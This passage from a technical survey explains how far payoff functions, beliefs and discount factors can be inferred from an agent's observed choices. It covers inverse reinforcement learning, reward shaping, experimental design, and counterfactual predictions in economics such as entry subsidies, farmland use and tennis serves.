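Two conditions can pass the rank test and still give payoff estimates too inaccurate to use. In the two rooms, any two different discount factors identify the payoffs, but solving for g and h means dividing by the difference between the factors. Suppose the observer overestimates the frequency of moving from B in the second condition by one percentage point. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.1, the two equations above then give payoffs that are wrong by about 0.05. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.49, the payoffs are wrong by about 2, which is as much as the agent gets for staying in A.

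This sensitivity is usually measured by the singular values of the matrix, which show how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. Cao and colleagues recommend comparing the largest with the second smallest, because the smallest is always zero due to the constant. In the two rooms, the second smallest falls from 0.38 to 0.009 when the second discount factor changes from 0.1 to 0.49.

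Errors in the transition rule cause a different problem, because they can make a matrix whose rank is too low appear to have the right rank. Random errors break exact relationships between the matrix's columns. An observer who estimates the transition probabilities should therefore not rely on the rank alone. Rolland and colleagues show that the true matrix passes the test if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is greater than ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. With 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.8ε. The error ε shrinks with the square root of the number of observed transitions, so halving it takes about four times as many observations.

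*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines, to measure how much two transition rules differ. The first angle is always zero, and all the angles are small if the rules are similar. A payoff inferred from two agents works better in a new environment when the second angle is larger.

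### If the payoff changes too

The method requires the payoff function to be the same in both conditions. An observer who compares patient people with impatient ones, for instance, assumes that the two groups want the same things.

Behaviour can sometimes show that this assumption is false. In the table of softmax choices, the log odds fell by 0.70 in both rooms when γ fell from 0.5 to 0.1. If the payoffs stay the same, the log odds must fall by the same amount in both rooms. If the payoff for staying in A had also dropped from 2 to 1, the log odds would have fallen by 1.79 in A and 0.79 in B, and no single payoff function could have explained both policies. Larger problems allow more such checks. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 equations, of which at most 19 are independent, so the data must satisfy at least 31 conditions if a single payoff function is to explain both policies.

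Other changes pass every check. Suppose the less patient agent also receives an extra 2 for being in A, whatever it does there. The log odds then fall by 0.49 in both rooms, and the observer finds a payoff function that fits both policies perfectly.

| Room | Action | Payoff with γ = 0.5 | Payoff with γ = 0.1 | Inferred payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 2 | 4 | 1.75 |
| A | move | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
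| B | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | move | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The inferred payoffs are wrong for both agents. They include a loss for leaving A and a gain for leaving B that neither agent has, so they are not a compromise between the two agents' payoffs either.

When the transition rule varies, r(s,a) stays the same only if the agent's payoff depends on what it tries to do. If the payoff depends on where the agent ends up, a jammed door changes the average payoff of trying to leave. Suppose an agent receives the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for the room it actually reaches. This term never affects the agent's behaviour under any transition rule, by the 1999 theorem. An observer who assumes a fixed r(s,a) would therefore recover the payoffs without the shaping term and wrongly conclude that the agent had no such term. The observer could expose this error by changing the discount factor, but never by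 changing the transition rule.

### Experiments on an exactly optimal agent

An exactly optimal agent's choices show only which action is better, so two conditions are rarely enough. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can build any environment from a given set of states and watch what the agent does in each. The agent's payoff depends only on the state. Their method has two stages.

1. The experimenter finds the best state with a knockout tournament. In each experiment, the remaining candidates are in pairs, and the agent can stay in one state of a pair or go to the other. This halves the number of candidates each time. A second tournament finds the worst state.
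2. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice in every other state. It can stay there, or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best state, where it remains. If it takes the gamble, the next experiment raises α for that state, and if it stays, the next experiment lowers it. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's payoff on a scale from worst to best.

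Each experiment tests all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With 1,000 states and an error of 1% of the payoff range, fewer than 30 experiments are enough. The experiments leave the payoff function's additive constant and scale undetermined, because the experimenter measures every payoff relative to those of the best and worst states.

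Known payments can fix the scale as well. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent's payoff in each task is the sum of a fixed, unknown part and a known part that the experimenter sets. In every state the agent can stay or go to a common reference state. The experimenter varies the known payment for staying to find the point at which the agent switches. If the unknown payoffs lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. Because the payments supply a unit, only the constant remains undetermined.

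The power to choose tasks matters because someone else may present the same task every time, and the observer will then learn nothing after the first. Even an experimenter who can set any rewards may fail to infer the payoff function accurately if the environment is fixed. Amin and colleagues show that the accuracy then depends on how much the agent's time in each state varies across its possible policies.

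Real experimenters usually have limited control. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a payoff of 10, five had a payoff of 1 and the rest had none. For each new maze, the experimenter chose from ten random candidates the one expected to rule out the most payoff functions in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's payoff averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With only one maze, the lowest error was above 5.

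### Choosing informative environments

Recent work extends this idea to agents whose choices vary. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a probability distribution over payoff functions. For each candidate environment, it draws payoff functions from this distribution, simulates how a softmax agent with each one would behave, and calculates how much an observer could expect to learn from the behaviour. It picks the environment where this amount is highest. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies the same criterion to other hidden features of an agent's decision-making and develops faster approximations, because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation. *CRED* (2026) chooses environments in which a person's preference between two courses of action would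 be most informative.

These methods choose well if their simulations are accurate, but the criterion alone does not bound the number of demonstrations an observer will need. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for softmax agents with a known noise scale and payoffs that are weighted sums of known features. Their observer first watches the agent in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the payoff. The observer then always chooses the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the features of the payoff that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. In the worst of the available environments, the loss from acting on the inferred payoff shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of available environments affects only the length of the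 first phase.

Villin and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones in simulations. Choosing between environments made no difference when they were all equivalent. When all were about equally different from one another, the method chose each about equally often. It helped most when only some environments resembled each other. It then mostly chose environments that had much in common with the rest, along with the one that had the least in common with them.

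In a second test, the observer could choose from 100 random mazes with three goals of unknown value. Without its first phase, the method did as well after 20 demonstrations as an observer who took the mazes in turn did after 100. The full method caught up with this version after about 60 demonstrations. The version without the first phase therefore worked best, but the guarantee does not cover it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the first phase is longer than it needs to be.

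The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, a softmax agent moves through it at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same payoff. The observer can then attribute the agent's preferences in other mazes to the goals.

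## What a recovered payoff can and cannot predict

An observer who cannot choose the agent's environment usually finds many payoff functions that fit the agent's behaviour. The observer can still rely on a prediction if all of these functions lead to it. Economists call a prediction about changed conditions a counterfactual, and they call a counterfactual identified if it meets this condition.

### A payment and a locked door

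Suppose the agent in the two rooms has discount factor γ = 0.5 and receives 2 for staying in A and nothing otherwise. An observer has instead inferred the shaped payoffs for Φ(B) = 10, which are 2 for staying in A, 5 for leaving it, −5 for staying in B and −10 for moving back. Someone now offers the agent a payoff of g for every step it stays in B.

With the true payoffs, staying in B forever is worth 2g, so leaving A is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2g = g. Staying in A is worth 4, so the agent leaves once g exceeds 4. With the shaped payoffs, staying in B forever is worth 2(g − 5), so leaving A is worth 5 + 0.5 × 2(g − 5), which is also g. The observer therefore predicts correctly when the agent will leave, even though they use the shaped payoffs.

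For an exactly optimal agent, this agreement is partly luck. A payoff of 2 for any action in A also fits the original behaviour, but an agent with that payoff leaves as soon as g exceeds 2. A softmax agent's choice frequencies rule out that alternative, so the payoff functions that still fit differ only by shaping. If λ = 1 and g = 2, they all predict that the softmax agent will stay in its current room 88% of the time.

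Now suppose nobody pays the agent, but someone locks the door from A, so an agent that tries to leave stays in A.

| Payoff function | Staying in A forever | Pushing at the door forever | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 | 0 | stays |
| Shaped | 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 | 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 | pushes |

The shaped payoff of 5 for leaving A was harmless only because losses in B always followed it. If the door were locked, the agent would collect the 5 at every step and never incur the losses.

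The observer can avoid this mistake by letting the payoff depend on where the agent ends up, but only if they know the payoff for trying to leave A and failing. With that knowledge, the shaping term for leaving A is 0.5Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 5 if the agent reaches B and 0.5Φ(A) − Φ(A) = 0 if it doesn't, and the prediction is correct. But the agent never tried and failed to leave A while the door worked, so the record is equally consistent with 0, 5 or any other value for failing.

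*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves a general version of this. Whatever average payoffs we assign to the actions whose effects differ between the old environment and the new one, some payoff function fits the old data perfectly and gives those actions those averages in the new environment.

The theorem applies even if every outcome possible in the new environment was also possible in the old one. Suppose the door jams on half of all attempts, and the observer knows that trying to leave A has an average payoff of 1. Failure and success might each have a payoff of 1, or failure might have a payoff of 101 and success a payoff of −99. If a repair reduces jamming to a quarter of attempts, the average stays at 1 in the first case and falls to −49 in the second.

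### Which changes have predictable effects

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives an exact test of whether a prediction is safe for agents with random shocks of a known distribution, which include softmax agents. Any two payoff functions that fit such an agent differ by a shaping term, γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). A prediction is safe if the change in conditions turns every such term into another shaping term, γE[Φ'(s')] − Φ'(s), where E now averages over next states in the new environment.

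| Change | Can the observer predict the new choices? |
|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to some payoffs | Always |
| Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number | Always |
| Removing an action | Yes, if the effects of the others stay the same |
| Multiplying only some payoffs | Only in special cases |
| Giving one group another group's payoffs | Not if only some actions' payoffs change; otherwise yes if actions have the same effects for both groups |
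| Adding an action | Only if its payoff and its effects are the same mixture of existing ones |
| Changing the transition rule or the discount factor | Only in special cases |

Multiplying a single payoff also multiplies any error in it, whereas adding a known amount leaves the error unchanged. Suppose someone doubles the agent's payoff for leaving A. The true payoff is zero, so doubling it has no effect. The shaped payoff rises from 5 to 10, and under the shaped payoffs an exactly optimal agent would start alternating between the rooms.

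The observer's ability to predict behaviour depends on whether the locked door removes an action or makes it fail. If the agent can still push at the door, the observer cannot predict whether it will. If staying is the agent's only option in A, every payoff function that fits the softmax agent predicts the same behaviour in B, where the agent now moves to A 69.4% of the time instead of 70.1%. Van der Laan and colleagues extend this result to agents that also become more or less careful when their options change, and give confidence intervals for the resulting change in total payoff.

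The observer must know the added amount in units of payoff. A government that plans a subsidy in dollars therefore needs to know what a dollar is worth to the people who receive it. Past responses to prices can reveal this.

Assumptions about the form of the payoff let an observer predict responses to more kinds of change. Many economic models divide the state into a part that the agent controls, such as whether a firm is in a market, and an exogenous part, such as demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that an observer who knows how profits depend on demand can also predict the response to more volatile demand. If the payoff could have any form, this prediction would usually fail.

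### A subsidy for entering a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate these results with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost in each later period it stays, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Demand can be high, medium or low, and the observer knows the firm's profits before fixed costs at each level. Economists often identify the remaining payoffs by assuming that either the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero. Both assumptions are false for this firm, but the payoffs inferred under either one fit its behaviour perfectly.

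The government then subsidises entry, either by a fixed 0.9 or by 10% of the entry cost. The true entry cost is 9, so the two subsidies are equal. The last two columns show how often a firm outside the market enters when demand is low. Without a subsidy, such a firm enters 73.0% of the time.

| Payoffs | Entry cost | Scrap value | Fixed cost | Entry with 0.9 subsidy | Entry with 10% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
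| True | 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Assuming no scrap value | −0.5 | 0 | 6 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Assuming no fixed cost | 113.5 | 120 | 0 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

The three sets of payoffs differ by shaping, and the potential for being in the market is 10 in the second row and −110 in the third. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, the second row's entry cost is 9 − 0.95 × 10 = −0.5. A subsidy of 10% of the entry cost becomes a tax when that cost is negative, so the model without a scrap value predicts that the subsidy will discourage entry. In the model without a fixed cost, the entry cost is so large that the 10% subsidy is huge, and the firm appears to enter and leave repeatedly to collect it.

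An economist who is unsure of the normalisation can still give reliable advice about a subsidy of a fixed amount, but not about one that covers a percentage of an unmeasured cost.

### Farmland in the United States

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also studied real decisions about whether to plant crops on American fields. Their data covered 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, with data for 132 of them starting in 2008. Fields in crops stayed in crops about 85% of the time, while fields that had been out of crops for two years were planted again only 1.6% of the time. Earlier work explained this persistence with a model in which leaving a field without crops had no switching cost or benefit, however long the field had been out of crops.

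To test the assumption of zero switching costs, the researchers used land sale prices. If many similar farmers compete for land, its price should equal the value of owning it, so the value function can be observed and no anchor is needed. The estimated average cost of taking a field out of crops in the year after a harvest was $2,380 an acre, not zero, and the cost of replanting was $1,229 an acre rather than $722. A statistical test rejected the assumption.

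The two models nevertheless predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in the returns from crops. But they predicted opposite effects from a fertiliser tax, which the researchers represented as an increase in the cost of replanting. The paper's theorem implies that the predictions would have matched for a tax of a fixed number of dollars per acre. The land prices support the second model only if the assumption about the land market is right.

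### Ranges instead of single predictions

When payoff functions that fit the same behaviour give different predictions, the observer can report the range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops methods for calculating such ranges, including ranges for average welfare, and applies them to firms' decisions to export. Adding mild assumptions about the payoffs can progressively narrow the range.

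The softmax agent's behaviour in the two rooms is consistent with any frequency of pushing at a locked door. If we assume that the immediate payoff for moving is no higher than the payoff for staying in either room, A must be worth at least 1.7 more than B to explain why the agent leaves B so often. This difference in value accounts for part of the agent's tendency to stay in A, so the immediate payoff for staying there exceeds that for leaving by at most 2. By assumption, the excess is also at least 0, so the agent will stay rather than push 50% to 88% of the time. The true figure is 88%, the top of this range.

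### Ambiguity and tolerance

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* provides a general way to check whether a data source is good enough for a given use of an inferred payoff function, such as predicting a response to a subsidy. The data are sufficient if any two payoff functions that would produce the same data would also give the same result in that use. Which payoff functions produce the same data is called the ambiguity of the data source, and which give the same result is called the tolerance of the use.

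For example, a softmax agent's policy is enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. But we can't predict noisy behaviour from an optimal policy alone, because an agent with a payoff for staying in A and an agent with a payoff for being in A share an optimal policy but differ in their softmax choices.

This comparison gives a partial order. Some data sources are strictly more informative than others, but in some pairs each source resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves, so combining them always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. For example, knowing the action values Q would rule out shaping, but would not show how an action's payoff depends on which next state follows. Knowing the total payoff of every possible course of events would show this dependence, but would not rule out all shaping.

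Anything calculated from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data. If Q is not enough to predict behaviour in a new environment, a policy derived from Q is not enough either, however sophisticated the algorithm.

### Distances between payoff functions

An engineer who tests an inference algorithm on a simulated agent knows the true payoffs and wants to measure how far off the inferred ones are. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because the true and shaped payoffs in the two rooms differ by up to 10 yet rank all policies the same way.

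A better method is to standardise both payoff functions before comparing them. This means subtracting from each the shaping term that makes the payoffs in every state average zero, then dividing by the square root of the sum of squares to remove the scale. The ordinary distance between the results lies between 0 and 2. Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure that also ignores shaping and scale in *Quantifying differences in reward functions* (2020).

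The distance between the true and shaped payoffs is 0 when the door from A works and 1.76 when it is locked, because whether a shaping term is harmless depends on the transition rule. A small distance in the environment where the observer collected the data therefore does not guarantee good predictions elsewhere.

The measure can also be too strict. When the door works, the payoffs for staying in A and for being in A are 0.58 apart, although the same policy is optimal for both. The distance reflects how the two payoffs rank all policies, including poor ones. Those rankings matter if the learner may not find the best policy.

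### Transfer to new environments

Observing an agent under two sets of conditions may be enough to predict its behaviour under a third, even if its payoff function remains ambiguous. Rolland and colleagues prove that this works for softmax agents exactly when observing the agent under the third would reveal nothing new about its payoffs. To check, the observer counts how many numbers in the payoff function stay free given the agent's policies under the first two sets of conditions, and how many would stay free if its policy under the third were also known. If the counts are equal, the first two policies are enough to predict the third.

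The locked-door case fails this test. The original policy leaves two numbers in the payoff function undetermined, and observing the agent with the door locked would leave only one, the harmless constant.

An observer who sees the agent in one environment with two different discount factors, which represent its patience, can predict its behaviour with any third discount factor if some action commutes with every other action, meaning that the order of the two makes no difference. An action that always leaves the state unchanged meets this condition.

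Rolland and colleagues tested transfer on a grid of 100 squares where wind from four directions could push the agent an extra step. The wind is exogenous, so no number of observed policies could identify the payoffs. Yet after observing policies under four wind distributions, they could compute the optimal policy for new distributions, and further observations added nothing. Similarly, two policies did not identify the payoffs of the investing firm described earlier, but they were enough to predict its behaviour when productivity was 15 times as volatile as in the more volatile of the two observed environments.

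These results assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the same conditions do not guarantee transfer when the observer has only a finite set of demonstrations. The observed environments must also differ enough from each other. The paper also proves that a payoff function inferred from a single agent can transfer if the transition rule changes only slightly.

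The two rooms show why small changes are safer. If the door from A jams on a share j of attempts, the shaped payoffs overstate the payoff for trying to leave by 5j. An exactly optimal agent with these payoffs still stays in A, as it should, unless the door jams on more than half of all attempts. But with Φ(B) = 1,000, the error would be 500j, and even rare jams would lead to a wrong prediction. Any such guarantee therefore needs a limit on the size of the payoffs.

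Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to transfer payoffs to a new environment once the observer has chosen a normalisation. The usual procedure infers the payoffs from an expert in one environment, then computes a policy for another, so any fitting error in the first step passes directly into the second. Their alternative solves both problems together, which removes the leading effect of this error, though errors in the estimated transition rules remain.

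The methods were compared on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. The target environment differed from the expert's in its patient dynamics, discount factor and noise scale. With 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the target environment, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the target values from 83 to 7. The resulting policy barely improved, as its shortfall from the best possible policy fell from 0.171 to 0.168. The joint method would therefore help a lot in estimating how much a patient's prospects would improve, but little in choosing treatments.

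Both methods used the no-treatment option as the anchor, and the researchers measured errors against payoffs normalised the same way. The experiment is therefore evidence about estimation error. It does not test the effect of a wrong anchor, an error that more data would not reduce. In the two-room example, the softmax agent would actually stay, rather than push at a locked door, 88% of the time. We would predict this correctly if we set the payoff for moving to zero, but we would predict 92% if we set the average payoff to zero and 98% if we set the payoff for staying to zero.

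### Claims about well-being

Economists often infer payoffs to find out whether a policy would make people better off. Here, "better off" means having a higher value V, so the conclusion depends on accepting the agent's own choices as the standard of welfare.

The ambiguity does not affect comparisons between two plans from the same starting point, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. It also does not change the effect of a payment of known size. If the exactly optimal agent receives 6 for each step it stays in B, its value from A rises from 4 to 6 under both the true and the shaped payoffs. Its value from B rises by 10 under both, from 2 to 12 under the true payoffs and from −8 to 2 under the shaped ones.

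A recovered payoff can correctly predict how behaviour will change without correctly predicting the change in well-being. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that predicting well-being requires an extra condition. In terms of shaping, the potential must stay the same. Doubling every payoff also doubles the potential, so it violates this condition. The exactly optimal agent's choices do not change, but its value from B rises by 2 under the true payoffs and falls by 8 under the shaped ones. In the entering-firm example, the 10% subsidy raises the value of a firm outside the market by 5.5 when demand is low. The model without a scrap value predicts a loss of 0.3, and the model without a fixed cost predicts a gain of 90.

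Whether a change helps the agent also depends on why its choices are random. Suppose the softmax agent starts in A and someone removes its option to leave. If its departures are mistakes, it gains about 0.34. If it leaves because of real but unobserved changes in its preferences, it loses about 0.11, because it can no longer act on them. Every payoff function that fits the behaviour gives the same two figures, but choosing between them requires knowing why the agent sometimes leaves.

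Comparisons over time are harder. When the agent moves from B to A, its value rises from 2 to 4 under the true payoffs but falls from 12 to 4 under shaped payoffs with Φ(B) = −10. Under both, the agent is better off than if it had stayed in B for another step, but it is better off than before only under the true payoffs. To determine which payoffs give the right comparison, the observer would need to see the agent choose between starting in A and starting in B, or find a direct measure of value such as the land prices.

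Payoffs are also hard to compare between people, because each person's payoffs are measured in units of that person's own noise. If a reform raises one person's payoff by 3 and lowers another's by 2, the total may still fall. It does if the second person's unit is worth twice the first's on a common scale, because the loss is then 4 of the first person's units. Converting both changes into money gives a common unit, but the amounts measure what people would pay, and a dollar may matter more to a poor person than to a rich one.

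Counting how many people gain avoids this problem, since it requires only the sign of each person's change in value. Rawat and Rust cite a finding of this kind about Danish car taxes, that most citizens could gain. But such a count can include only benefits that people's choices reveal. A car buyer's purchase has almost no effect on the air they breathe, so it cannot show how much they value cleaner air.

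## When beliefs, patience and rationality are also unknown

So far the observer has known what the agent believes about its environment, how heavily it discounts the future and how reliably it picks the better action. In practice an observer has to guess these things, and a wrong guess combined with a wrong payoff function can still fit the agent's behaviour. In the two rooms, the observer would have to infer four payoffs, the four transition probabilities that the agent believes in, and a discount factor, but a softmax agent's policy still supplies only two numbers.

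### Bets on rain

Suppose two people can bet on tomorrow's weather, and each bet pays x if it rains and y if it stays dry. Ann thinks the probability of rain is 1/2, but money is worth twice as much to her on a rainy day, perhaps because she will need a taxi. Ben thinks the probability is 2/3 and values money equally in any weather. The bet is worth

½ × 2x + ½ × y = x + y/2 to Ann, and

⅔ × x + ⅓ × y = ⅔(x + y/2) to Ben.

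Ben's figure is always two thirds of Ann's, so they rank all bets the same way, and no record of their bets can show who believes what.

Decision theorists say that Ann has state-dependent utility, because what a prize is worth to her depends on the state of the world. Bets reveal only the product of a state's probability and the utility of the prize in that state. An observer can therefore assign any positive probabilities to the states and adjust the utilities to fit. The usual solution, which Leonard Savage adopted in 1954, is to assume that utility does not depend on the state. An observer who assumes this would wrongly conclude that Ann believes the chance of rain is 2/3. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the assumption arbitrary and untestable, since a person's true utilities could have a different scale in each state even when their choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions.

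Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made a related point in 1990 using two currencies. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not it rains, they think the probability of rain is 1/2. But suppose a dollar will buy 200 yen if it rains and 100 yen if it doesn't. The person is then also indifferent between winning 200 yen if it rains and winning 100 yen if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that yen have a constant value would conclude that the person thinks the probability of rain is 1/3.

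Some kinds of state-dependence can show up in choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses a Mr Smith whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one version, winning x is worth x to him if she lives and only √x if she dies. Suppose he thinks she has a 50% chance of dying and a 10% chance of recovering within a week. With a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the quick recovery (0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.5 × 10 = 5). With a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to him whether she lived or died would infer from the first bet that quick recovery is likelier and from the second that death is, and so could tell that the assumption was wrong. Ann's bets never conflict in this way, because her utility in the rain is a fixed multiple of her utility in the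 dry.

Robert Aumann described the Smith case in a letter to Savage, who admitted that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". The problem does not affect predictions of bets, but it matters when the observer wants to use the belief as information, as Mrs Smith might if her husband were a surgeon.

### Ways to separate belief from utility

More evidence about the weather does not help distinguish Ann from Ben. If a forecast triples the odds of rain, Ann's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and Ben's from 2:1 to 6:1, and Ann's double weight on rainy days still makes up the difference. They could choose differently if both had to replace their own probability of rain with the same given one. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) builds a theory on this idea, combining a person's actual preferences with those they would have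 under a hypothetical probability distribution. With the chance of rain set at 90%, for example, Ann would accept a bet that wins 1 in the rain and loses 12 in the dry (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 12 = 0.6), while Ben would refuse it (0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3).

*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* later pointed out that the 1983 system does not guarantee a unique belief, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical distribution. An alternative system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee a unique belief.

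Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, proposes a method that uses only bets. A woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery are misleading. Suppose he joins a drug trial, and she knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. The observer offers her bets on which one he received. Some of these bets count only if he recovers, and others only if he does not. Money has the same value throughout each kind of bet, so that value cancels and the bets reveal her beliefs.

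Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%. Her bets show that she considers the placebo 25% likely if he recovers and 56.25% likely if he doesn't. These must average to the announced 50%, so her overall probability of recovery q satisfies 0.25q + 0.5625(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 20%. So she puts the probability that he receives the placebo and recovers at 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 10%, her original belief about his chance of recovery on the placebo.

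The method fails if she thinks the drug is useless, because both bets then give 50% and q could be anything. It also assumes that, once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. Tsakas concedes that no bet can test this assumption, but an observer can make it plausible by choosing a suitable treatment or using some other side event, such as an announcement that a doctor of uncertain competence has predicted recovery. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Tsakas's method avoids hypothetical preferences, but it needs an assumption about what the woman cares about.

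### Beliefs about the environment

An agent that acts over time also has beliefs about the transition rule. Whatever rule a softmax agent believes in, some payoff function fits its policy, so an observer cannot rule out any belief about an environment from behaviour in that environment alone. The softmax agent in the two rooms, for example, moves from B 70% of the time. If the observer supposes that the agent thinks the door is locked, then the agent believes both actions in B lead back to B, and its payoff from pushing at the door must be 0.85 higher than from staying put.

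Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the transition rule from data and assume the agent believes it. Alternatively, the observer can fix the payoff and infer the beliefs.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, did this with professional players, who presumably want to win. A server chooses whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are about the chance that each serve lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. The researchers also estimated the true chances from match records and computed the best serves. If Nadal had served optimally to Djokovic, his chance of winning a service game would have risen from 71% to about 92%, provided Djokovic did not adapt. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players'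 poor choices mainly to false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than to an inability to optimise.

The beliefs they inferred depend on how far ahead they assumed the server plans. When Murray served to Djokovic, he won 72% of his service games. If he is assumed to plan for the whole game, the beliefs needed to explain his serves imply that he would win 58%. If he is assumed to plan only to the end of the current point, they imply 72%. Models that assumed less planning ahead usually fitted better. Ten pairings of top players were compared using the standard criterion for choosing between models. The best model assumed planning for the whole game in one pairing, for the point in four and for a single serve in three. In the other two, a purely descriptive model did best.

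Two features of the method limit what it can show about beliefs. It fits a single set of chances to both the players' serves and the actual results of those serves, which pulls the inferred beliefs towards the truth. The payoff also includes only winning, so a server with correct beliefs who avoids certain serves because they strain his shoulder would look like one with false beliefs.

### The discount factor

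As with beliefs, any discount factor γ fits any softmax policy if payoffs are unrestricted. An anchor action doesn't help identify it. The table shows what an observer infers from the softmax agent in the two rooms if they correctly assume that moving has a payoff of zero but have to guess γ.

| Assumed γ | Payoff for staying in A | Payoff for staying in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.85 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 (true) | 2 | 0 |
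| 0.9 | 1.64 | 0.36 |

All three rows fit the agent's behaviour perfectly. An observer who thinks the agent ignores the future concludes that it leaves B because it dislikes B. One who thinks the agent is very patient concludes that it likes staying in B but prefers its prospects in A.

If the observer also knew that staying in B and moving out of it have the same immediate payoff, any preference for moving would have to come from future payoffs, and only γ = 0.5 would fit. Economists look for restrictions of this kind, an approach that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar. Rawat and Rust credit Abbring and Daljord (2020) with showing that certain restrictions on payoffs identify the discount factor under rational expectations.

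A typical case is a shop that announces a price rise for next week. Nothing about buying today has changed, so if customers stock up now, they are looking ahead. Comparing this with their response to an immediate price change shows how much weight they give to next week. But customers who don't believe the announcement will look impatient, so the result needs an assumption about beliefs.

A restriction may also leave more than one possible discount factor. Suppose an agent is indifferent between doing nothing, which has a payoff of 0, and a plan with payoffs of 4 now, −13 at the next step and 10 at the step after. Then its discount factor γ satisfies 4 − 13γ + 10γ² = 0, which holds for both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8.

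Observing agents with different horizons can take the place of a restriction on payoffs. Rawat and Rust report that Yao and colleagues (2024) identify both the payoffs and the discount factor this way. The earlier example with a deadline shows how this can work if we add a third step. Softmax agents then move from B 50% of the time with one step left, 67.2% with two and 69.7% with three.

With two steps left, the log odds of moving from B are 0.717. This is γ times the advantage of spending the last step in A. The observer cannot separate these two factors, because the advantage includes an unknown difference between the payoffs in the two rooms. With three steps left, the log odds are 0.833. The unknown difference adds the same amount to the advantage of A in both cases, so the observer can calculate from the choice frequencies that the advantage is 0.232 larger with three steps left. The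 log odds are 0.116 larger, so γ is 0.116/0.232 = 0.5.

### Agents that change their minds

A constant discount factor may be the wrong model. Experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a payoff t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a payoff of −1, exercising at the next step has −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode. At the start, buying and then exercising is the best plan, because it is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent prefers to go home for 0. Exponential discounting, with weights γᵗ, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

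What the agent does depends on how it handles the conflict. It might fail to foresee its change of mind, buy the membership and then go home. It might foresee the change and not buy, or it might stick to the original plan. If an observer assumed exponential discounting and saw the agent buy a membership and go home, they would have to conclude that it doesn't mind paying for memberships.

Suppose the observer correctly models the agent as discounting hyperbolically, foreseeing its own later choices and picking actions with softmax frequencies, with λ = 1. The observer also knows that the payoffs for going home are zero. Even then, the following two payoff functions lead to the same behaviour.

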